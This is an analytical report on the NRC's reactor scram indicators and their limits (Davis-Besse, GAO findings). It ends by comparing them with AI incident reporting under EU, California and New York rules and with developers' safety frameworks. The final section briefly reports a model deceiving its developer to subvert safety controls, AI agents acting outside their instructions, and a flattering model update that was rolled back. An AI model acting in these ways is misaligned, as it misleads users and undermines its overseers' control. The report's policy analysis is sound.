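In the trial, plants reported the same eight scrams under the old and new indicators. The NRC staff then reviewed the reports of all 92 scrams that the industry had in 2000 before the trial and found 13, or about 14 percent, that the new indicator would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have made the indicator count six of them, but the working group tried and failed to write one for the other seven.

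The search of past scrams was much more informative than the trial. If the new indicator missed 14 percent of scrams at random, it would still have had a 30 percent chance of catching all eight in the trial. The missed scrams would also have mattered more than 14 percent suggests, because the white threshold depends on so few events. At that rate, a reactor with exactly four scrams in a full year of operation would have had a 46 percent chance of staying green because at least one was missed.

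The new indicator also did not solve the problem that had prompted it. The NRC concluded that it would not reduce the potential for unintended consequences and would probably increase it. The NRC based this on judgment, since the trial compared two sets of reports and did not examine how operators made decisions. But a crew worried about the count seems to have little reason to behave differently under an indicator that had counted the same eight events.

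The working group had also asked whether companies could report the new figures accurately and without extra work. The proposed indicator would have been no more burdensome to report, but the clarifications needed to count the missing scrams could have required more discussion with the NRC. In March 2002 the NRC announced that it would keep the original scram indicator unchanged.

### Canada's automatic trips

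Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), has a similar measure that may leave manual scrams out. The CNSC's *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* (2024), a one-page form, collects the number of automatic trips by each reactor's shutdown systems and the reactor's critical hours. The formula is the same as the American one, including the 7,000 hours. The note that gives the formula refers to "unplanned reactor trips", which could include manual ones, but a company that follows the data row will report only automatic trips.

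Counting only automatic scrams reverses the incentive in the water-level example. Tripping the reactor by hand adds nothing to the count, while waiting adds 0.9 of a scram on average if an automatic trip is 90 percent likely. This encourages the crew to act early, but it also lets them keep a serious upset out of the count by tripping the reactor just before the automatic system would have. Grand Gulf's manual scram of August 8, 2020 would not have been counted, even though a real turbine valve fault led to it.

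The NRC's choice to count manual scrams seems right, because the indicator is meant to measure upsets and nobody has shown that it makes operators hesitate to shut down a reactor. A regulator with evidence of such hesitation might reasonably exclude manual scrams and accept a less complete count. The American and Canadian rates are not comparable unless the Canadian figures also include manual scrams.

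### Scrams with loss of normal heat removal

After an ordinary scram, the plant removes decay heat with much of the equipment it uses at power. Steam turns back into water in the condenser, and the main feedwater pumps return it to make more steam. If this route fails, the plant has to rely on backup systems, and one more failure could be serious. From the start, the oversight process therefore had a separate indicator for scrams with loss of normal heat removal.

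This indicator's definition soon caused trouble. The 2000 trial tested a revised version, under which the pilot plants reported two scrams. They reported none under the existing guidance, although the NRC thought both events should have counted there too. Two was a plausible number, since the agency had expected 2.42 events at these plants in six months, based on industry experience from 1987 through 1995. Missing two was a large error for an indicator that turned white at the third event in three years. The NRC kept this indicator too, but with the revised definition, which NEI published in January 2002.

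Questions remained after the revision. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for NEI, Riti (2026) recalls concerns about unclear definitions, inconsistent reporting and possible effects on operators' decisions. The complications indicator, which replaced the older measure in 2007, covers several kinds of trouble after a scram, including the loss of main feedwater.

### Six questions after a scram

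The company puts each unplanned scram through a flowchart of six questions. One "yes" makes the scram complicated, and a second complicated scram within four quarters turns the indicator white. There are two versions of the flowchart. In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water from the core boils separate water in steam generators. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the reactor vessel itself. In Revision 7 of the guideline, NEI sets out the questions, which the table paraphrases:

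| Subject | Pressurized-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Control rods | Did two or more rods fail to go in fully? | Was there any failure to reach, or to confirm, a rod position that keeps a cold core shut down? |
| Steam | Did the turbine fail to trip? | Did normal pressure control fail after the initial upset? |
| Electricity | Did an emergency electrical bus lose power? | Same |
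| Emergency water | Was there a safety injection signal? | Was there a Level 1 injection signal, which calls for low-pressure injection? |
| Main feedwater | Was it unavailable, or impossible to recover with approved procedures? | Same |
| Procedures | Did the crew need another emergency procedure to finish its response? | After the initial upset, did pressure or water level still call for emergency procedures? |

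Each question has its own allowances. A pressurized-water reactor may have one stuck control rod without a complication being counted, because its designers assumed that one might stick. The turbine has tripped properly if the automatic signal, or an operator using a single switch, shuts off its steam. If the crew has to close valves one by one, that counts as a complication. A loss of emergency power does not count if the diesel generators restore it automatically or an operator does so from the main control board within ten minutes. It does count if the operator has to go to the back of the board or elsewhere in the plant.

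The crew must be able to restart main feedwater within about 30 minutes, using procedures already in force and without repairs. The question does not apply during a startup if main feedwater was not yet in service.

NEI gives two examples of the question about pressure control in boiling-water reactors. In both, a pressure controller fails, the reactor scrams, and relief valves open. In the first, the valves close, but pressure rises again and they reopen, so the answer is "yes". In the second, the reactor has little decay heat and its steam line drains are open, so pressure stays down, the valves close and stay closed, and the answer is "no". The question therefore measures how much trouble the crew faced rather than which part failed.

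Several rules also reduce the temptation to avoid a safe action. A steam generator leak too large for the normal pumps counts as a complication whether or not the crew uses safety injection, so the crew gains nothing by holding back. The feedwater criterion is whether the system could have supplied water, so a crew can choose a backup pump without making the scram complicated. Crews can also use the mildest of the guidelines for restoring safety functions without that effect. However, starting safety injection as a precaution still turns an ordinary scram into a complicated one.

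The questions apply only during the "scram response", which lasts until the crew has finished the response procedures and the plant is stable. The 2019 dispute at River Bend was about when this period ended.

### Two scrams through the flowchart

NEI works through realistic cases in an appendix. In one, operators at a pressurized-water reactor trip the reactor by hand because a valve that regulates feedwater to one of four steam generators is unavailable. Emergency power stays on, and there is no safety injection signal. The feedwater pumps can restart and supply the other three steam generators, so main feedwater counts as available even though a feedwater fault caused the scram. The crew finishes responding to the scram without using another emergency procedure. If the rods have gone in and the turbine has tripped, this is an ordinary scram, which adds one to the scram indicator and nothing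 to the complications indicator.

In another case, a fault develops on a transmission line belonging to a neighboring electric cooperative, and a bad connection prevents the breakers from isolating it. Over about eight minutes, more faults occur and about six miles of the line fall to the ground. The disturbance trips one of the reactor's coolant pumps, and the resulting low flow triggers an automatic scram. The other three coolant pumps then trip, along with all the pumps that send cooling water through the condenser. Pressure in the reactor rises until two relief valves open briefly. The crew restarts the coolant pumps about 32 minutes after the event began.

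The answer to five of the questions is "no" because the rods go in, the turbine trips, emergency power stays on, nothing triggers safety injection, and the crew needs no other emergency procedure. But the main feedwater pumps run on steam that must exhaust to the condenser, which cannot accept it without cooling water. The answer to the feedwater question is therefore "yes", so the scram counts as complicated.

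Complicated scrams, like ordinary ones, count regardless of who is at fault, so this one counted even though all the plant's equipment worked as designed and the fault was another company's. NEI notes that the answer would have been "no" if the plant had had an electric main feedwater pump that could run without the condenser. The same electrical faults could therefore cause a complicated scram at one plant and an ordinary one at another. This difference is partly justified, because the plant with the electric pump has another way to remove heat. But a plant with steam-driven pumps and very reliable backups would get no credit for the backups.

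### Benchmarking and the single threshold

In the NRC's benchmarking, the criteria identified every serious scram that the agency checked and had enough information about, but a flowchart that classified every scram as complicated would have done so too. The finding that only about 5 percent of plants would have turned white is somewhat reassuring. If the 92 scrams in 2000 had been spread at random over the 103 reactors and all had counted as complicated, more than a fifth of the reactors would have had at least two. The criteria must therefore exclude a good share of ordinary scrams.

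The complications indicator has only a white threshold because the NRC could not tie it directly to risk. Even among scrams with loss of heat removal, the added risk varied widely between plants in the 1999 models. The indicator combines those scrams with ones involving stuck rods, lost power and other problems, and a scram with one "yes" answer counts the same as a scram with six. No single yellow threshold could represent the same added risk for all of these scrams at every plant.

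As a result, the complicated-scram indicator cannot go beyond white. A reactor with five complicated scrams in a full year of operation would be white, the same as a reactor with two. The five scrams would also put the first reactor's unplanned scram indicator at 4.0, which is white too. Since white inputs no longer combine to move a reactor to Column 3, it would stay in Column 2 unless inspectors found something worse.

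The threshold also measures a reactor's underlying performance only roughly. If complicated scrams occur at random, a reactor that averages one every two years has only about a 9 percent chance of being white at the end of a given year.

### The case for retiring the indicator

In April 2026 NEI asked the NRC to drop the complications indicator. Riti argues that it is redundant because everyone already knows what happened by the time it turns white. Every complicated scram is already counted in the scram indicator, and the NRC follows up every scram and can send more inspectors after a significant one. If a deficiency contributed to the event, the agency can rank it as an inspection finding.

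Riti also objects that the threshold has no link to modeled risk and that the criteria do not suit every design. The AP1000, for example, is a newer reactor whose safety systems work without powered pumps, so losing main feedwater may matter less there than at an older plant. According to the NRC's summary of a September 2025 meeting, Southern Nuclear had proposed adjusting the indicator for these reactors.

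Finally, Riti says that the indicator causes too much argument. Four of the eight formal questions that companies submitted to the NRC about any indicator since 2022 concerned this one. Seven of the 30 questions in an older list, in NEI's Revision 7, were also about complicated scrams. Between 2009 and 2011, for instance, the NRC decided that a scram at Wolf Creek was complicated and that scrams at Brunswick and Robinson were not. King's description of scram data as objective fits the count of all scrams much better than the count of complicated ones.

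But four questions in a little over four years is about one a year for the whole fleet, which is a small burden. Companies have asked more questions about another indicator, the index for backup safety systems. About a dozen of the 30 questions in Revision 7 concerned that index, although it covers five systems and the NRC reports a separate value for each.

The complaint about a missing link to risk also applies to other indicators. The NRC could not tie unplanned power changes to risk, and it based the scram indicator's white threshold on what was unusual in the industry. Benney reports that NEI has also asked the NRC to retire the index for backup safety systems. The NRC calculates that index from models of individual plants and sets its thresholds as increases in core damage frequency, so a missing link to risk cannot be among NEI's reasons for opposing it.

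Riti is right that the complications indicator gives little early warning, but the NRC has not presented it as an early warning. The NRC's technical basis describes power changes and safety system failures as the leading indicators, and scrams, complicated scrams and the safety system index as the more risk-significant measures they lead to.

### What a severity count adds

The redundancy argument holds only if the total would prompt the same response, and often it would not. A reactor that runs all year and has two scrams, both complicated, has a scram rate of 1.6, which is well within green. But its complications indicator is white, which puts the reactor in Column 2 and requires a supplemental inspection. Without the complications indicator, the reactor would stay in Column 1 unless inspectors issued a finding of white or worse, or another indicator left green.

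Inspection findings can't fully replace the indicator because a finding requires a deficiency on the company's part, and the grid fault in NEI's example might not involve one. The NRC's follow-up also starts with individual events, whereas a white indicator makes the company look for what its scrams have in common, as it did at Salem. Two complicated scrams in a year deserve that kind of review at least as much as four ordinary ones.

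A severity count can also rank plants differently. At two hypothetical reactors, an ordinary scram has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ending in core damage and a complicated one has a 1 in 50,000 chance. The first reactor has three ordinary scrams in a year, and the second has two complicated ones.

| Reactor | Scrams | Scram rate over a full year | Combined chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 ordinary | 2.4 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
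| Second | 2 complicated | 1.6 | 40 in 1,000,000 |

The total makes the first reactor look worse, although the second has run about 13 times the risk. Real complicated scrams vary too widely for the indicator to measure this difference, but it at least distinguishes the two reactors.

On balance, the indicator seems worth keeping. It catches some reactors that the scram indicator would leave green, and it leads only to a small inspection and the occasional dispute. Riti's point about plant design is a good reason to rewrite the feedwater question, perhaps by giving credit for other reliable ways of removing heat, but not to stop separating serious scrams from routine ones, particularly when the NRC is cutting its baseline inspections.

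### The NRC's response

At a public meeting on April 23, 2026, the NRC, in Benney's words, acknowledged receipt of NEI's two proposals. It took no position on either. The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026), dated the same day, lists the complications proposal, which would abolish that indicator, as "Under Review". A request to adapt the indicator's criteria for the AP1000 reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4, is waiting for that review.

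The NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly Public Meeting Announcement* (2026) put the white papers on the agenda again for July 23, with 20 minutes for both their status and an unrelated question from the Hatch plant. The notice for the September 24 meeting, the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Public Meeting* (2026), gave no agenda. As of December 2026, no decision appears to have been published, and the complications indicator presumably remains in force.

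## Judging what the scram count misses

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracked nozzles in the head, and its boric acid had eaten away the steel. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2006), the subcommittee's chairman said that less than half an inch of metal remained. The NRC estimated that no US reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island. Yet all of Davis-Besse's ratings for that quarter were green, as Lochbaum points out in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* (2014).

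### Why the ratings stayed green

A scram count could not have shown the damage, because hidden damage of this kind does not trigger a safety system until something fails. Weakened steel holds the pressure until it breaks, so no reading would have crossed a limit and tripped the reactor. If the head had broken, escaping water would have lowered the pressure and the reactor would have scrammed, but the count would have gone up by one only after the accident had begun.

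The scram indicator was never meant to cover the vessel, which belongs to the barrier integrity cornerstone. That cornerstone has its own indicator for leaking coolant, but it was green too. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, the agency and the industry had considered this type of corrosion in 1993 and thought it unlikely to get far because somebody would notice the leak first.

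Inspectors did not find the hole either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011), Lochbaum's review of the first ten years, quotes an NRC task force on the reasons. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so the regional office gave priority to other plants, and inspector posts at Davis-Besse were vacant for long periods. The plant received far fewer inspection hours in 1999 than other single-reactor plants in the region. The colors did not exist yet, so they cannot have created the plant's good reputation, but the reputation persisted after the NRC introduced them. In March 2001, an inspection team concluded that the company identified and resolved its problems properly. In August 2002, the NRC told the company it could not restart the reactor until it had fixed the programs the team had approved.

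The task force concluded that the event was preventable, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Department of Energy summary. One of the causes it named was the NRC's failure to use information it already had. The NRC had the authority to order a shutdown, and says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that it would have done so had it known about the corrosion. Senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One recommendation was to improve the leakage indicator.

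### What GAO found

In its 2006 report, GAO concluded that the indicators had not helped the NRC find poor performers as early as it had hoped. The NRC had expected about 5 percent of plants to be outside green on each indicator, but fewer than 1 percent were. GAO also heard of several cases in which an indicator was green even though the equipment was not in order. At one plant, the indicator for the emergency warning system had always been green, although the system did not always work properly.

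Inspection findings covered a much wider range of severity than the indicators did. From 2001 through 2005, inspectors issued more than 4,000 findings, of which 98 were worse than green. Seven were yellow and five were red, while no indicator was worse than white in those years. One red finding was for the hole at Davis-Besse and one was for a failed steam generator tube. The other three concerned auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply backup cooling, at two other plants.

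GAO made three recommendations, all about safety culture, which it considered the main weakness that Davis-Besse had exposed. None called for a different scram indicator. GAO asked the NRC to keep evaluating its new safety-culture measures and strengthen them if necessary, to develop indicators of safety culture, and to publish a list of plants with persistent weaknesses in areas such as human performance and problem solving. The NRC generally agreed, and GAO has closed all three recommendations as implemented.

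The NRC added guidance on safety culture to its most intensive inspection procedure and put the list of plants on its website. Its response on indicators was weaker. In 2009 it added a measure of how well its own safety-culture initiative was working, rather than a measure of the plants. None of the indicators NEI listed in 2020 covers safety culture.

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) examines whether financial pressure could make plants less safe. Officials from the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety organization, said that if a plant cut corners on safety systems, its indicators would likely worsen. GAO reported this view without testing it. Davis-Besse is a counterexample, because its indicators stayed green while its owner, as the company later conceded, put production ahead of safety. GAO also found that 91 of 94 reactors were in Column 1 in June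 2025 and the other three were in Column 2.

### The view from the Union of Concerned Scientists

The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the oversight process from its first year but consistently preferred it to what came before. Lochbaum (2001), in *Comments on ROP's First Year*, called it much better than its predecessor, a year before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. The 2011 review describes Davis-Besse as the process at its worst but still finds more good than bad in the decade. By 2016, Lochbaum was calling the process the second best thing the NRC had done in forty years.

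The review cites Palo Verde in Arizona as a success. When the plant's ratings first slipped, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. Extra inspections then found more problems, the reactors moved to worse columns, and the owner replaced the senior managers. The review is less favorable about how long some reactors stayed in trouble. Twenty spent at least 40 percent of the decade outside Column 1, including Oconee Unit 1 at 67.5 percent.

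Lochbaum also argued that because the indicators were almost always green, a reactor's column was determined by inspection findings, which depend on judgment. The review suggests that the NRC may have sometimes adjusted findings to match the number of inspectors available. As evidence, it cites accounts from people inside the agency and the similar average number of reactors outside Column 1 in the NRC's four regions (six, six, six and five).

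The regional figures are weak evidence. About 22 percent of all reactors were outside Column 1 in a typical quarter. At the same rate everywhere, the regions would have had about six, seven, five and five such reactors, which is almost exactly what the review found. The insiders' accounts are harder to dismiss but also harder to check, and the review calls the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal. A later article, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety Imperfection*, argues that the process is not prone to grade inflation. It notes that Point Beach Unit 1 was in Column 1 for only 22 of the first 56 quarters.

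### Does the count come too late?

Scrams usually come before an accident but after the poor maintenance or training that causes them. So a scram count may give early warning of an accident but show a plant's decline only after it has begun. The NRC's own comparison with its earlier ratings suggests that the count is a poor early warning of decline, since the scram indicator was not white for any watch-list plant in the year before the plant joined the list.

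Salem is a more encouraging case. Unit 1 had four scrams in 2000, and its white indicator is the first entry in GAO's chronology of the site. PSEG traced the scrams to human performance, failing equipment, and weaknesses in procedures and preventive maintenance. The NRC inspected in March 2001 and accepted the company's plan. Two years later, the agency concluded that all three reactors at the site had a persistent problem with evaluating and correcting faults, and it did not close the issue until March 2006. In 2004 it also went beyond its normal process because of doubts that workers felt free to raise safety concerns.

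The scram indicator at Salem turned white more than two years before the NRC recognized the broader problem, which was early enough to act on, but the NRC was satisfied too soon. Learning how often this happens would require studies of many plants, because Salem is a single site that later became notorious.

### Do bad years predict worse ones?

In *Characteristics of Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (2005), Eide of Idaho National Laboratory tested whether poor performance lasts. Eide ranked plants by how often they had certain upsets in 1997–1999 and again in 2001–2003, counted how many of the ten worst were on both lists, and did the same for the reliability of two kinds of backup equipment. The last column below is an estimate of how many would be on both lists by chance, based on a fleet of 69 pressurized-water and 34 boiling-water reactors.

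| Measure | Plants on both lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upsets, pressurized-water reactors | 2 of 10 | About 1 |
| Ordinary upsets, boiling-water reactors | 5 of 10 | About 3 |
| Loss of the condenser, pressurized-water reactors | 1 of 8 | About 1 |
| Loss of the condenser, boiling-water reactors | 4 of 10 | About 3 |
| Emergency diesel generators | 1 of 10 | About 1 |
| Standby turbine-driven pumps | 1 of 10 | About 1 |

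Eide concluded that most plants recover within a few years, but that boiling-water reactors may be an exception. That exception is uncertain, because chance alone would put five or more boiling-water reactors on both lists for ordinary upsets about one time in ten.

Eide then examined ordinary upsets at pressurized-water reactors year by year from 1988 through 2002. Out of 1,014 reactor-years, 64 had a count so high that a reactor at the industry average would have had less than a 5 percent chance of reaching it. Eide expected about 51 from luck alone, a rough figure because upsets come in whole numbers. Of the 64, 54 stood alone and the other ten formed five pairs of consecutive years. If the 64 had been scattered at random, seven or eight would have been next to another one. A bad year therefore did little to predict another. Either most bad years were bad luck or the companies fixed the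 causes quickly, and the counts cannot show which.

An older study found more continuity in plant performance. *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992) used plant and company data from the mid-1980s to predict results on six NRC indicators, including scrams, in 1987 and 1988. Past performance was the most consistent predictor for most of the indicators. Reactors scrammed far more often then, so their counts depended less on luck, which may explain why the result differs from Eide's. But Nichols and colleagues warned that their findings could not predict when an individual plant would run into trouble.

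Neither result settles whether frequent ordinary scrams predict more serious events. Eide came closer by comparing the plants that had the most ordinary upsets with those that most often lost the condenser, a more serious event. In 1997–1999, only one of the eight pressurized-water reactors on the condenser list was also among the ten worst for ordinary upsets. In 2001–2003, five of eight were, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Boiling-water reactors showed the same change, from one in ten to six in ten. Eide could not explain the change. Because the comparison covers events in the same period, even the 2001–2003 overlap does not show that one kind of event predicts the other.

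The industry's research institute, EPRI, also looked for leading indicators, but only one plant had enough data for statistical analysis. Some indicators at that plant were different before a successful outage than before a poor one, but two outages are too few to prove much. No published study appears to have followed reactors with high scram rates to see whether they later had more serious events.

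Such a study would probably have too few cases. In the mid-1990s, events with a chance of core damage above 1 in 100,000 occurred in roughly 3 or 4 percent of reactor-years. If 95 reactors ran for ten years and 2 percent of their yearly readings were white, there would be 19 white readings. On average, fewer than one of these would be followed by such an event in the next year if white readings were unrelated to risk, and about two would be if white readings meant triple the risk. That difference is too small to detect with confidence. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence against the scram count, but the NRC also cannot claim that the record has confirmed the count's predictive value.

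### How much does a green rating reveal?

The complaint that nearly every reactor gets the same color is partly about thresholds. GAO's comparison of 5 percent with 1 percent makes the indicators look less sensitive than they were, because the NRC had based many thresholds on each plant's highest recorded value, whereas GAO counted quarterly readings, most of which are not a plant's worst. If each of the 15 indicators GAO examined had an independent 5 percent chance of leaving green at a given reactor at some point in five years, about 54 percent of reactors would have had at least one indicator outside green. The actual share was 55 percent. The match is partly luck, since the NRC did not set every threshold this way, but it suggests the indicators were working roughly as designed.

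By the end of 2019, however, every indicator at every reactor was green and every reactor was in Column 1, according to NEI, so the NRC could not use the colors to decide where to look. Plant managers had told GAO that they often act well before an indicator reaches its threshold. If they act by repairing equipment, an indicator can serve its purpose without changing color. But a company can also manage its margin to the threshold, as PSEG once did at Salem.

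The scram count still contains much of the information lost in the color. In the earlier example, a fleet has 90 good reactors that average one scram a year and 10 bad ones that average three, all running the whole year. The table shows how likely a reactor in this fleet is to be bad, given its result.

| Result | Color | Chance that the reactor is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | None | 10% |
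| No scrams | Green | 1.5% |
| One | Green | 4% |
| Two | Green | 12% |
| Three | Green | 29% |
| Four or more | White or worse | 67% |

Knowing only that a reactor is green lowers the estimated chance that it is bad from 10 percent to about 7 percent. The scram count is much more informative, because a reactor with three scrams is about twenty times as likely to be bad as one with none. The objection therefore holds for the colors but is too strong if it extends to the count itself.

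### Few scrams, failing safety systems

A reactor can also have a low scram count while its safety equipment is broken, and better thresholds would not help with that. The invented reactor from earlier has one upset a year and a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000. If poor maintenance makes its first backup fail once in 10 demands instead of once in 1,000, the core damage frequency rises a hundredfold to 1 in 1,000, but the reactor still scrams once a year. On average, ten years would pass before an upset exposed the fault. Tests should find it sooner if they exercise the broken part.

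The three red findings on auxiliary feedwater pumps show that the problem is real. The oversight process has separate indicators for backup systems, but Lochbaum complained in 2001 that the one for unavailable safety systems excluded design deficiencies, although a system that fails because of its design is as useless as one that fails for any other reason. The exclusion also put companies that searched for design flaws at a disadvantage, because they had to pay for the search and the repairs, while competitors that did not look avoided those costs and kept their green ratings. The NRC replaced this indicator in 2006.

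The NRC's main answer is that inspections cover what the indicators leave out, and the yellow and red findings show that inspections could reveal problems the indicators missed. But this depends on inspectors closely examining plants that appear to be doing well, which they did not do at Davis-Besse. The NRC is also now cutting baseline inspections, which makes its answer less reassuring.

The oversight process also accepts that some serious events, such as a broken coolant pipe, can occur without warning from any indicator. This is reasonable for sudden failures but a poor excuse for Davis-Besse, where the damage took years to develop and left signs that people could have followed up.

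### The industry's reading of the trend

NEI sees the long improvement in the indicators as evidence of safety. By its figures, US reactors had 285 unplanned trips in 1988 and 44 in 2018. NEI argues that a well-run plant is a safe plant because reliable equipment both keeps it running and makes it safer. To support this, it ran NRC risk models for six common plant types with current and older data on upsets and equipment failures. Core damage frequency was on average 4.3 times lower with the current data. Fewer upsets alone lowered it by a factor of 3.0, and better equipment reliability by a factor of 2.1.

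The argument is fairly strong for the fleet as a whole. A fall from 285 trips to 44 is far too large to be chance, and fewer upsets mean fewer occasions for a backup to fail. The equipment data also weaken the objection about broken safety systems, since they show that backups became more reliable while scrams became rarer.

But the models are not independent evidence that plants with fewer scrams are safer. NEI put lower upset frequencies into them, so the estimated risk had to fall. The models also assume, as NEI notes, that each plant fully complies with the regulations and its license. Davis-Besse was running with a leak that its license did not allow. A model with that assumption would have lowered the plant's estimated risk for every scram it avoided and left out the hole in the vessel head.

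## Checking what already triggers scrutiny of AI developers

A US reactor operator must report a scram within hours, even if there was no damage or injury. AI developers also have to report certain events to governments, but nearly all involve serious harm. Developers generally don't have to tell anyone when AI safeguards work as intended.

### Incident reports

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the two American laws call frontier models. New York's rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

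| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious damage to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office | No set response |
| California | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority | Review developers' reports and publish anonymized totals every year from 2027 |
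| New York | Nearly the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Publish annual reports |

The EU deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, a company following the code sends an update every four weeks after its first report until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It has to describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause. It must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and incident databases.

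The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. The nuclear industry needed a detailed guideline and dozens of rulings to settle what counts as a scram, and AI companies have nothing similar yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or recall it were due to start on August 2, 2026. An incident report may lead the Commission to use these powers, but no particular incident requires it to.

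California's law has one category that does not require injury. An article in the National Law Review describes it as a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert safety controls. New York has a similar category, but it applies only outside testing and only if the deception increases catastrophic risk, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. These categories are the closest either law comes to counting near misses, but they cover models getting around safeguards, whereas scrams are safeguards working as intended.

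A California report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Developers and members of the public file reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports. The annual totals will not identify companies, so people outside government cannot use them to compare developers, although anyone can look up a single reactor's scram record.

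New York's shorter deadline is one of the state's main departures from California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new office can write rules, so it could eventually define incidents more precisely. It will share enforcement against large developers with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Events this serious should be too rare to count usefully. If all frontier developers together averaged one reportable incident every two years, and incidents were independent, California's annual report would list none in 61 percent of years. If the underlying rate tripled, it would still list none in 22 percent. Core damage is also too rare for the NRC to count usefully, which is one reason it counts scrams.

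Lesser events are much more common. From late August to mid-October 2026, cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). California requires a report of such a case only if it caused serious harm or involved the kind of deception the law describes. A rollback is one of the few things a developer does that resembles shutting down a reactor, but none of the three sets of rules treats withdrawing a model as reportable in itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the Future of Life Institute that it had rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after finding it overly flattering.

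China has a lower threshold for reporting. Under rules from 2023, AI providers must promptly remove unlawful content and report both the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute treats this as a system for policing information, so regulators would learn little from the reports about whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

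AI companies use thresholds, mostly in their safety frameworks. These are published policies that name dangerous capabilities, explain how the company will test for them and commit it to stronger protections once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its protection standards AI Safety Levels. In the policy that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in November 2025, it promised to notify the US government if a model required protections above the second level. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". It said it would aim to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached one and posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. The institute found no comparable notification commitments from OpenAI or Meta.

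These thresholds concern what a model can do, usually as measured in tests, so a model can cross one before any customer has used it. Dangerous requests that its safeguards block don't count toward a threshold, even if there are a million of them. The frameworks are comparable to rules that help determine which safety systems a nuclear plant needs, whereas the scram indicator measures how often a running plant needs those systems.

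It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research and development (R&D), meaning AI that does the work of building better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw a private version of the company's risk report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026 were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A regulator can tell whether a reactor's scram rate has crossed a threshold by dividing one figure by another.

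Like the NRC's Action Matrix, a company's framework sets out in advance how it will respond when a threshold is crossed. But the company itself sets the threshold, judges whether its model has reached it and can revise the framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds. Two companies with equally capable models may therefore be obliged to respond differently.

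### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking what a model can do to how well its safeguards work, using two terms from ordinary risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. The developer first decides how much risk is tolerable, then sets paired thresholds for the two indicators. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator has to reach the matching one.

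To take an example with invented numbers, a pair of thresholds might require that once a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, its safeguards stop at least 99 percent of attempts to misuse that skill in a trial attack. If they stop only 95 percent, five times as many attempts get through as the threshold allows, and the company must improve the safeguards or restrict the model.

This goes further than a capability threshold because it also tests the protections. But the two numbers in the example don't measure how often people try to misuse the model. If safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts, then on average one attempt gets through in a month with 100 attempts, and 100 get through in a month with 10,000. The framework could include a count of attempts as another risk indicator, but that count would need its own definition and threshold.

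Campos and colleagues say they draw on risk management from nuclear power, among other industries. No published proposal appears to adapt the NRC's scram indicator or its color thresholds to AI.

### METR at Anthropic

Outside assessors began working inside the leading AI companies in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Сизов reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station in large banks. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

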